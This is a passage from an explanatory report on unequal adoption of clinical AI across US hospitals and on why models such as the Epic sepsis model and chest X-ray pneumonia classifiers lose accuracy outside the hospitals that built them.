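| Epic (other EHR vendors) | +21.0 | +20.2 |
| 400 beds or more (fewer than 100) | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Top fifth by operating margin (the rest) | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Nonprofit (government-owned) | +8.2 | +5.1 |
| Urban (rural) | −0.2, not significant | −1.8, not significant |
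| Most deprived fifth of areas (the rest) | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| Critical access (other hospitals) | −8.2 | −3.1, not significant |

A hospital system can spread the cost of a contract, an installation and a specialist team across its members, while an independent hospital must bear it alone. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) found an even larger advantage in the same 2025 survey. They counted a hospital as a user only if it had a technology both inside and outside its EHR, and system-affiliated hospitals were 31 to 40 points ahead, depending on the technology. Their model leaves out EHR vendor and operating margin, so the estimate may include some of the benefit of having Epic or more money. Hospitals in an accountable care organisation, a group of providers that can earn more by holding down the cost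 of their patients' care, were 18 to 22 points ahead. Competition made no consistent difference, although Chen and Yan had expected hospitals with few competitors to use less AI.

Urban location had almost no effect in Richwine's model. The raw gap in predictive AI use between urban and rural hospitals was 25 percentage points in 2024, but the model's margin of error rules out an adjusted difference much larger than 4 points in either direction. Both results can be true if rural hospitals lack AI because more of them are small, independent, short of money or using an EHR other than Epic. On this reading, a rural hospital in a prosperous system with Epic is about as likely to have predictive AI as a similar city hospital. An independent city hospital with thin margins may be as unlikely to have AI as an independent rural one, and a rural-only subsidy would not help the city hospital.

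The rural gap still affects patients, who have to use the local hospital as it is. Location may also be an underlying cause. A remote town has fewer patients and specialists, which can keep its hospital small and poor, and in the model those effects are counted under size and margin. The model also has a separate estimate for critical access status. Most critical access hospitals are rural, so their 8-point shortfall in predictive AI is partly a rural shortfall. Chen and Yan found no significant rural gap under their strict definition. When they counted use either inside or outside the EHR, rural hospitals were 7 points less likely to have older, non-machine-learning predictive models. Rural hospitals also reported about 0.5 fewer generative AI uses out of eight.

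None of these estimates shows what would happen if an independent hospital joined a system or bought Epic. Systems may prefer to acquire hospitals in good financial shape, and hospitals that could afford Epic were probably better off to begin with. Adopting one technology also seems to lead hospitals to adopt later ones. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that in 2024, hospitals with machine-learning models in their EHR were 26 percentage points more likely to be using or planning generative AI than hospitals with no predictive AI. After the researchers adjusted for experience with predictive AI and for EHR vendor, independent hospitals were no longer significantly behind.

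Hospitals with AI also differ in how many things they use it for. In 2025, system-affiliated hospitals reported 1.6 more of the 16 uses than independent ones, and hospitals with Epic reported 2.0 more than those with other vendors. Critical access hospitals that had AI reported about as many uses as similar hospitals without that status.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Richwine and colleagues suggest that the divide may be starting to narrow, because critical access hospitals were significantly behind in predictive AI but not in generative AI. Their plausible explanation is that many generative AI tools, such as scribes, need little structured data from the EHR and are available from more suppliers. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from a third party, compared with 68% of those with predictive AI.

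The statistical evidence that the critical access shortfall is smaller for generative AI than for predictive AI is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from 3.3 to 13.1 percentage points for predictive AI, and from a shortfall of 7.9 points to a lead of 1.6 for generative AI. These intervals overlap a lot, so the two gaps may not differ significantly even though only the predictive AI gap is significant. When the researchers tested for differences directly, the effects of most hospital characteristics did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI. Having Epic as the EHR vendor made as much difference to the use of generative AI as to the use of predictive AI, which would be surprising if generative AI had made hospitals less dependent on their EHR vendors.

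An adjusted analysis of the 2024 survey had already found no shortfall in critical access hospitals' current or planned use of generative AI, although their unadjusted rate of use was 24%, compared with 35% at other hospitals.

Tracking one technology over several years would give better evidence than comparing two technologies in one year. ASTP/ONC's figures for predictive AI allow a comparison between 2023 and 2024, and the results are mixed. The urban–rural gap fell from 29 to 25 percentage points, the gap by system membership barely changed (50 to 49), and the gap between critical access hospitals and other hospitals rose from 28 to 30.

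The size of the gap between hospitals also depends on how it is measured. In 2024, system-affiliated hospitals led independent ones by 49 percentage points in predictive AI and by 22 points in generative AI. The relative gaps were nearly the same, with system-affiliated hospitals 2.3 times as likely to have predictive AI and 2.4 times as likely to have generative AI. The percentage-point gap was smaller for generative AI because fewer hospitals of either kind had it.

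Hospitals with many Medicaid patients seem to have caught up somewhat. In 2024, the 20% of hospitals with the highest Medicaid share were 5 percentage points less likely than others to be using or planning to use generative AI, after adjustment. In 2025, the adjusted difference in use was close to zero. The two statistical models differ, so this comparison is rough.

Differences in whether hospitals use AI at all will shrink as the overall rate approaches 100%. This already happened with certified EHRs, which nearly all hospitals had by 2023, but rural hospitals still lagged in the more advanced functions. Surveys that record only whether a hospital has AI could miss a similar lag.

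### Regional clusters

Hospitals with AI are also concentrated in certain parts of the country. Hwang and colleagues studied more than 3,500 hospitals for an article in *Nature Health*. According to a summary by the data-analysis company Cytel, *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals May Tell* (2026), the ability to exchange data was the strongest predictor of whether a hospital had predictive AI. Hospitals in medically underserved areas, or in areas with a shortage of healthcare, were less likely to have it. *The Landscape of AI Implementation in US Hospitals*, Health AI Partnership's announcement of a talk by the researchers, describes "hotspots" and "coldspots" of AI use, with the areas of greatest need less likely to benefit.

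An earlier version of the study, *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, used 2023 data from 3,092 hospitals. It reports that over 67% of AI implementation did not match critical needs such as provider shortages. That percentage depends on how one defines need and mismatch, so the finding that AI use is clustered is firmer. The factors associated with AI use also varied by region, so the researchers doubted that one national strategy would work everywhere.

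Liu found a similar pattern by county. Clinical AI was most common in metropolitan and coastal areas, including the Northeast and parts of the West Coast. It was least common in parts of the South, Appalachia and the Great Plains, though these maps count blank questionnaires as non-use. Regional averages also hide differences between nearby hospitals, as Chen and Yan's maps often show users and non-users within the same hospital region. How much this matters to patients depends partly on how far they must travel to the next hospital.

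### What a reported "use" can mean

These surveys record what one person at each hospital reports. A hospital that answers yes may be using a model to score every inpatient or trying out an AI scribe in one clinic. *Clinical AI Adoption Patterns Among U.S. Hospitals*, a preprint that aims to build a finer measure, notes that most attempts to classify hospitals' AI rely on yes-or-no indicators or ad hoc counts of tools. Such measures don't show how many patients a tool reaches, whether staff act on its output, or whether it is accurate.

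These surveys also define predictive AI broadly, including older statistical formulas such as APACHE IV, which scores how ill a patient in intensive care is. In 2024, only 52% of hospitals had machine-learning models in their EHR, compared with the headline figure of 71% for predictive AI. Much of the recent growth has been in office work, which may do little for patients' health. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, while the share using it to predict inpatients' risks stayed about the same.

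In 2025, 1,712 hospitals ticked at least one predictive use, but only 1,605 said they had predictive AI, so at least 107 gave inconsistent replies. The 2024 question on generative AI may have overstated its use among hospitals in health systems, because it asked about the hospital or its health system. A small member hospital could truthfully say yes even if only the system's main hospital used an AI scribe.

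Surveys may also overstate AI use, even after weighting for hospital size and ownership, because a hospital with no spare IT staff may be less likely both to reply and to have AI. Counting hospitals that don't reply as non-users probably understates AI use. Liu counted them this way and placed 56% of hospitals in the tier with no reported clinical AI.

### Vendor records and insurance claims

Vendors' records offer a check on the surveys. Using Epic's records, Yang and Graetz (2026) found in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* that by June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals with Epic had installed an AI scribe from its marketplace or were installing one. After adjustment, the rate was 68% in the quarter of hospitals with the highest operating margins and 58% in the quarter with the lowest. It was 65% in metropolitan areas and 54% elsewhere. The rate varied most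 by ownership, at 70% for nonprofit hospitals, 45% for government hospitals and 29% for for-profit ones.

Factors other than money also influenced which hospitals had a scribe. Hospitals with the most patient visits and inpatient days per staff member were more likely to have one than those with the fewest (73% against 62%). Hospitals that receive extra federal payments for treating many low-income patients were also more likely to have one than other hospitals (64% against 58%). Yang and Graetz did not adjust for system membership, so the higher rate among metropolitan hospitals does not necessarily contradict Richwine's result.

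These records can overstate adoption, because Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in a health system that had bought a scribe, including any that the rollout had not reached. Even so, their figure of 62.6% is lower than the 73% of all hospitals that reported a scribe in the 2025 survey, although one would expect hospitals with Epic to be above average. The survey ran until October and covered scribes from any supplier, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the rest may be due to hospitals overstating their use of scribes in the survey.

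Insurance claims record some AI use by individual patients. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured adults for AI software that insurers pay for separately. Billed uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but over the whole period only 8,272 people, or about one in 1,900, received any. Three-quarters of the uses were for one service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Claims miss most hospital AI, including sepsis scores and scribes, because it never appears on a patient's bill.

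Among patients whose place of residence was known, 89% lived in a metropolitan area, compared with about 86% of all Americans at the 2020 census. The difference is small, and people with private insurance may be more likely than other Americans to live in these areas. A better test would compare the 89% with the figure for the other 16 million adults in the database, but the study doesn't give it. The study also found that only 12% of users belonged to health maintenance organisations, insurance plans that limit patients to a set network of doctors. Without the share of all members in such plans, one can't tell whether their patients received less AI.

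Insurance claims also depend on payment rules. DOTmed, a trade news site, reports on a study of 2,116 Medicare stroke admissions at 1,076 hospitals between October 2020 and December 2023. Medicare was then paying hospitals a temporary supplement for certain AI software, and hospitals billed for it in 14.8% of eligible cases over the period. The rate reached 21% in 2022 and fell in 2023, as the supplement's billing code was being phased out. Hospitals may well have kept using the software after they stopped billing for it.

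### Other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is much thinner. *Moving beyond Technical Issues to Stakeholder Involvement* describes "islands of innovation" in Japan and the United Kingdom, where particular hospitals or universities are ahead of the rest, but this is its authors' impression from their own experience. The count of working tools under England's AI Diagnostic Fund is firmer, but it leaves out any tools that trusts outside the programme bought themselves, and it covers a programme that the government chose to fund.

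It is therefore hard to say how far the American pattern applies elsewhere. Size and money probably matter in most countries, but the advantage of using Epic may be more specific to the United States, where Epic leads the market.

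## Why a tool built in one hospital can fail in another

A hospital that can afford an AI tool and connect it to its systems usually gets a model trained on data from other hospitals' patients. If its own patients are different, or if it records care differently, the model's output can be wrong even when the software runs as intended.

### Where training data come from

Three Stanford researchers, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, reviewed five years of published studies that had trained deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) to make diagnoses. They explain in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Stanford HAI, 2020) that such models are prone to bias when their training data are too few or too alike. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 71% of the US studies whose data the researchers could trace to a location used patients from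 California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients from those three states alone. None of the studies used patients from 34 other states.

That count is now old and covers research papers, not products, but newer audits of other data sources have found a similar concentration. Many imaging methods start in public competitions, where teams train models on a shared dataset and the organisers rank the results. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 competition tasks from 2018 to 2023 and found US data in 70% of them and African data in 1%. The median task drew its images from one centre and two devices. These competitions can lead to products. MammoScreen, a breast-screening tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), grew out of one.

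The patients in public datasets are also less varied than the number of datasets suggests. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans and found that 51% of the cases were reused and 75% came from North America and Europe. One collection, CT-ORG, took 94% of its cases from an earlier one called LiTS. A developer who trained a model on LiTS and tested it on CT-ORG would mostly be testing it on scans used to train it. Poorer countries are often missing altogether. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country.

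For products on sale, the public record mostly covers testing, and a manufacturer may have trained its model on other data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 18% of 691 devices cleared by 2023 had reported where their study sites were. There has been some progress since the early devices. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read the FDA's public summaries for 1,227 AI devices. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of using old records, stayed at about 10%. (The language model's count of sites matched human readers' counts about 82% of the time.)

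More test sites help only if they differ from one another. Results from five teaching hospitals with similar scanners and specialists may be a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a 20-bed hospital. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and 23 of those trials ran only in the United States. They report, without giving a count, that most of the trials took place in single academic centres or highly resourced health systems.

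Research from rural hospitals is especially scarce. About 56 million Americans live in rural or borderline rural areas, but *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found only 26 studies of AI in rural American healthcare since 2010. Twelve described data systems and other infrastructure. Of the 14 that covered predictive models, only one tested its model on patients from a different place. None of the 26 covered generative AI, and none brought AI for reading scans to a rural hospital, where specialists are often in short supply. Half of the studies reported a lack of reliable data, or too few patients, as an obstacle.

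Two of the studies compared urban and rural patients directly. Some comparisons showed no statistically significant difference, but where there was one, the models performed better for urban patients. Brown and Davis counted only studies explicitly described as rural, and their search ended in April 2025, so they would have missed newer work and any large study that included a rural hospital but did not identify it as rural.

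### How AI use feeds the next model

Price (2019) explains in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* that developers keep going back to the same hospitals mainly because those hospitals have the data. Few US hospitals had an EHR in 2008, so for years only the early adopters could supply long patient histories. A hospital also needs staff who can check its records, put them in a usable form and comply with privacy law, and these costs burden small hospitals most. By 2019, more than 500 AI studies had used MIMIC, a public dataset taken entirely from one Harvard-affiliated hospital in Boston.

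Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also points to reputation and legal risk. A famous hospital's name helps to sell a product, and a developer may expect regulators, courts and insurers to treat a model more favorably if it was trained on the work of leading doctors. Any one of these motives might be enough to keep developers using data from the same hospitals even after data from small ones became available.

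Using AI then strengthens the pattern. A hospital that runs a sepsis score can record each score, what the staff did about it and how the patient fared, and a developer can use those records to improve the next version. A hospital without the score has no such records, and one that has the score but no staff to collect the results may have few. Price calls the hope that medical AI will correct itself through use "illusory" for hospitals with few resources, because they lack the data needed to correct it.

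Epic's *Cosmos* shows how such a loop can work on a large scale. It pools the records of 310 million patients at 2,358 hospitals, all from health systems that use Epic's EHR, and supplies tools that clinicians use during care. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes models trained on the records of 118 million Cosmos patients to predict the next events in a patient's history. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) presents a model of the same general type for both children and adults. Hospitals with Epic are already the most likely to have predictive AI, and through Cosmos they also supply data for new models, which hospitals with another vendor's EHR cannot do.

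A pool of 2,358 hospitals is far more varied than one Boston teaching hospital, and it must include many community hospitals. For models built from such a pool, a hospital's EHR vendor may matter more than whether the hospital is academic. How much accuracy a hospital loses by being outside the pool depends on how much its patients and records differ from those in it.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

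Let $X$ stand for the information a model receives about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. A predictive model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of the condition given that information. One can write the overall pattern of patients at a hospital in two equivalent ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

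Dataset shift means that $P(X, Y)$ differs between the training data and the hospital using the model. Statisticians distinguish three kinds by which part of this distribution changes.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of patients, $P(X)$, while patients with the same information still have the same risk, $P(Y \mid X)$. A rural hospital, for example, may have more patients over 85 than the hospital that supplied the data. A model that had learned the right risk for every kind of patient would still work there, but models often estimate risk poorly for kinds of patient they have rarely seen. Price cites a study of New York City hospitals in 2009, in which a Black patient was only a third as likely as a white patient to be treated at an academic medical centre, after adjustment for insurance, age and sex. A model trained on data from those centres would have seen too few Black patients.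 Boston's academic centres showed no such gap, so one can't assume that every elite hospital has the same bias.

Covariate shift can also lower AUROC even when every risk estimate is correct. If a hospital's patients are all of similar age and health, their true risks are close together, so a model with perfect estimates will still have trouble ranking patients who have the outcome above those who don't.

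**Label shift** is a change in how common the disease is. $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, which means that sick and healthy patients each look as they did in the training data, but their proportions differ. This also changes the risk for a given set of signs, because where the disease is rarer, a patient with suspicious signs is more likely to be healthy.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between signs and disease, beyond what a change in disease frequency would produce. The cause is often a factor missing from the model's inputs. Price gives the example of clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent heart attacks and strokes. It works less well in people with a certain gene variant, which is carried by 10–20% of people of European descent and 40–77% of Pacific Islanders. In the early clinical studies, 95% of participants were of European descent. A model trained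 on those patients without genetic data would overestimate how well the drug works in a hospital with many Pacific Islander patients, even if their ages and test results matched those of the study participants.

A hospital may well have all three kinds of shift at once. They call for different remedies, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

### The same tool where the disease is rarer

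The effect of label shift is easy to calculate. Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used in one hospital where 10% of patients have the condition and in another where 2% do.

| For every 1,000 patients | Condition in 10% | Condition in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
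| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The tool is just as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones at the second hospital as at the first. But nearly half of the alerts are correct at the first hospital, while staff at the second face about six false alerts for each correct one. The second hospital gets four-fifths fewer correct alerts, but its staff have only a third fewer alerts to check (114 instead of 170).

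If a model reports a probability instead of an alert, one can correct it for the new disease frequency using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. With $p$ for the share of patients who have the condition,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

For a patient with an alert, the old odds of disease are 80 to 90, or 0.89. Changing the disease frequency from 10% to 2% multiplies these odds by 0.18, giving 0.16, or a probability of 14%. This is one simple form of recalibration. It requires a reliable estimate of local disease frequency, which a hospital with few cases may not have.

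The correction also assumes that sick patients look the same in both hospitals, and they may not. If a small hospital transfers its sickest patients early, those who remain have milder disease, which is often harder to detect. The tool's sensitivity would then fall below 80%, and its actual positive predictive value could be lower than 14%.

A low positive predictive value is not always a reason to reject a tool. Six false alarms for one early diagnosis may be acceptable if an alert leads a nurse to take another look at the patient, but probably not if it leads to a long ambulance transfer. The absence of an alert is also more reliable at the second hospital, where 99.5% of patients without one are free of the condition, compared with 97.6% at the first.

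### Shifts that come from a hospital's equipment and records

Two hospitals can treat similar patients and still give a model different data, for example because they use different scanners. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems for breast screening on images from two manufacturers, Philips and GE. Women at the different sites were similar in age and breast density, and a similar share had cancer. When the researchers chose each system's cut-off using Philips images and applied it to GE images, the cancer detection rate fell by 13% to 33%, depending on the system. When they did the reverse, each system found more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% for one system and by more than 430% for the other two.

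A hospital that buys an older or second-hand machine could have the same problem, and so could a well-resourced hospital that replaces its scanners. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists new equipment, new scanning protocols and sudden changes in disease frequency, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, among the reasons a model can get worse over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) at the University of Chicago found that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.76 on the institution's first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from almost a year later. Changes over time could explain the drop, but so could a lucky split of the first set into training and test patients, which the team investigated by redrawing the split 200 times.

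Hospitals differ in how they keep records as well as in their scanners. Developers usually train a model on complete past records, in which each reading appears at the time a nurse took it. In a hospital where nurses enter readings late, the model has fewer recent readings to use than it had in training. A model can also learn from how often staff take readings, because nurses check a patient more often when they are worried. If a ward has too few nurses to do this, the model may wrongly classify its patients as stable.

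A model can underestimate a patient's risk when their medical history is missing, because many models treat an unrecorded disease as one the patient doesn't have. At a hospital without access to outside records, as is common in deprived areas, a patient with kidney failure may get the risk score of someone with healthy kidneys.

Even the wording of notes can affect how well a tool works. Price describes an algorithm that searched the records of lung cancer patients to find those likely to respond to targeted drugs. It worked well in Washington state, where it was built, but poorly in Kentucky, partly because the records there were worded differently.

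### When a missing test looks reassuring

Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so a test order is itself a clue about the patient. A model can learn from the order as well as from the result, which becomes a problem in a hospital where doctors have other reasons not to test.

When doctors suspect sepsis, they commonly measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients with the same illnesses, and doctors at both suspect sepsis in the same 200. The hospital whose data trained the tool tests all 200, but the second hospital's laboratory closes at night, so only 40 get the test there.

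| Group of patients | Training hospital | Hospital with limited laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected and tested | 200, of whom 30 have sepsis | 40, of whom 6 have sepsis |
| Suspected but not tested | None | 160, of whom 24 have sepsis |
| Not suspected, not tested | 800, of whom 8 have sepsis | 800, of whom 8 have sepsis |
| Sepsis among all untested patients | 1% | 3.3% |

At the training hospital, a missing lactate result is a good sign because it means no doctor was worried, and only 1% of untested patients have sepsis. At the second hospital, the rate among untested patients is more than three times as high, and it is 15% among the 160 whom doctors suspected of having sepsis but couldn't test. A model that learned from the training hospital will tend to score these 160 patients too low because their results are missing. The model also uses blood pressure, temperature and other signs,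 so its estimate may not fall to 1%, but the missing result will still lower it. This is a concept shift caused by the laboratory's opening hours.

The model can also overestimate risk. If a hospital tests every patient's lactate on arrival, a result no longer means that a doctor was worried. At the training hospital, 15% of tested patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients who all get the test, 3.8% would have sepsis, and the model might raise many false alarms.

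Filling each gap with an average value, a common way to handle missing data, does not solve the problem, because the model would then treat the 160 untested patients as if their lactate were unremarkable. Interpreting a gap correctly requires knowing why the test wasn't done, and the record seldom includes the reason.

### The pneumonia models that could tell hospitals apart

The best-known demonstration of such a shortcut comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested models on more than 158,000 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana, whose images were used only for testing. The table shows each model's AUROC on patients whose images were not used to train it.

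| Trained on | Mount Sinai patients | NIH patients | Mount Sinai and NIH combined | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. The model trained on both had a high AUROC of 0.931 when tested on the two hospitals' patients together, but within each hospital it was no better than a model trained there alone. Much of its high combined score came from distinguishing between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a model could do well by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score. Zech's team calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861.

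The images made this shortcut easy. A separate model correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have hidden the source, because most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether differences in disease frequency had inflated the scores, the researchers built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.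 Because only the split had changed, this is good evidence that it caused the inflated scores.

Similar shortcuts exist within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a model could tell the two departments' images apart without error. Patients on the wards had pneumonia more often (41% against 33%). A model could also learn that portable X-rays mean pneumonia, because staff use them for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. A small hospital that took all its X-rays with a portable machine might then get many false alarms. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to recognise the chest tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and then miss a collapsed lung in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

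The study also gives a real example of the effect of disease frequency. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of cases, the Mount Sinai model's alerts were correct 48% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the lower frequency of pneumonia at NIH would have reduced the figure to about 2%. The rest of the drop came from a higher rate of false alarms among patients without pneumonia.

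Some of the contrast between the hospitals is artificial. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case of pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which inflated the hospital's 34% pneumonia rate. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. The model trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUROC in Indiana, so combining data from several hospitals may well have helped, but it would have been a mistake to expect an AUROC of 0.931 there. The study explains how a model can depend on the source of its data, but none of the three sources was a small hospital with few resources, so it can't show how much accuracy a rural hospital would lose. Later tests of commercial tools, including the Epic sepsis model, are better evidence of that loss.

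### Accurate advice that a hospital cannot follow safely

Price's main argument concerns a problem that would remain even if a model understood every patient perfectly. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, wherever the patient is. The best treatment also depends on what the hospital can do. Price uses the term "contextual bias" for the errors that arise when AI moves from hospitals with many resources to hospitals with few. (Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, apply it more broadly to any large variation in performance from place to place.)

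Price gives the example of a surgeon who starts a routine operation to remove an inflamed gallbladder and sees signs of cancer. An expert team with the right instruments can remove the cancer at once, which gives the patient the best chance of survival. A less experienced surgeon may tear the gallbladder and spill cancer cells through the abdomen, so it is often better to stop and send the patient to a specialist centre. An algorithm that had learned only from expert surgeons could recommend going ahead in both cases.

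Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of patients at a leading cancer centre survive for two years on a powerful chemotherapy combination and 50% on a milder one. At a community hospital without specialist nurses to catch dangerous side effects, the figures might be 45% and 50%. A model trained at the cancer centre would recommend the powerful combination everywhere. Its prediction would be correct for the centre but wrong for the community hospital, because the hospital itself affects the outcome and a model trained on data from only one hospital can't learn how.

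Price worries more about treatments that a hospital can provide but can't provide well than about advice it can't follow at all. Impossible advice is less dangerous because staff notice it immediately. If a model recommends a PET scan and the hospital has no PET scanner, the patient doesn't get one. Over time, though, a hospital that keeps seeing the same recommendation may buy an expensive scanner it doesn't need.

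Price admitted in 2019 that he could not yet point to a case where this had happened. The nearest example may be IBM's Watson for Oncology, which based its treatment recommendations on the practice of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, its recommendations matched local doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of gastric cancer cases in China. The low agreement suggests that one hospital's habits are a poor guide to practice elsewhere, though it doesn't show whose decisions were right.

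Gaulin's *Harvard Researchers Warn Contextual Errors May Limit Medical AI Across Clinical Settings* reports on a *Nature Medicine* article that proposes ways for AI to adapt to different clinical settings. TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics* quotes Marinka Zitnik, a co-author of that article, who calls contextual errors "a broad limitation" of all the types of medical AI now in development.

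One reply is that all medicine has this problem. Most doctors train in academic hospitals and then adapt to wherever they work, and they can ignore an algorithm just as they can ignore a textbook. Price answers that textbooks give reasons for their advice, while many models don't, so a doctor can't tell whether a recommendation depends on equipment the hospital lacks. Doctors may also defer to the software, and the places where AI could help most may have no specialist to overrule it. This answer is weaker for current language models, which can explain their advice and take a list of the hospital's staff and equipment into account. But that list doesn't show how often a given operation goes wrong at the hospital, and a small hospital may have done too few to estimate the rate.

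One should compare a tool with the care patients get now, not with a perfect tool, and Price largely accepts this. In 2016 Liberia had 298 doctors, six of them eye specialists, for 4.5 million people. A model that is less accurate there than in Boston could still prevent a great deal of blindness. Training a separate model for each poor setting could do harm, because a model trained only on data from clinics without specialists would not reflect what specialists know. Price also cites a study in which small critical access hospitals did as well as larger ones on common operations, so advice about those operations may transfer without much loss.

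This reply is a convincing argument against withholding AI from poorer hospitals until it works equally well everywhere, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is better than a hospital's current care. A tool that finds a few more cases but sends many healthy patients on long journeys for further tests could leave a remote community worse off, and no one could predict this from the accuracy figures of the hospital that built it.

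## How tools have performed outside the hospitals that built them

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful first case because several teams have tested it in different kinds of hospital. It also affects many patients, and Dutta and colleagues think it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in medicine.

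### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a regression formula that gave each item of patient data a fixed weight, the same at every hospital. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and checked the formula on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

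*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At a cut-off of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients, but only about one alert in eight was correct, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

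The gap came partly from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and did not credit the model for alerts sent after a clinician had acted.

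Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, and later studies confirm that the method strongly affects measured accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues found published AUROCs for version 1 ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. The study with the highest figure identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic had. The drop to 0.63 at Michigan is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital.

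Epic disputed the Michigan result. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The argument about the cut-off is weak. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and changing the cut-off does not change the AUROC. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics promptly. But to find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of these patients.

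A 2023 study led by Patrick Lyons gives a clearer picture of how much the hospital itself matters, because one team compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in one network. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table lists the hospitals from lowest to highest sepsis rate.

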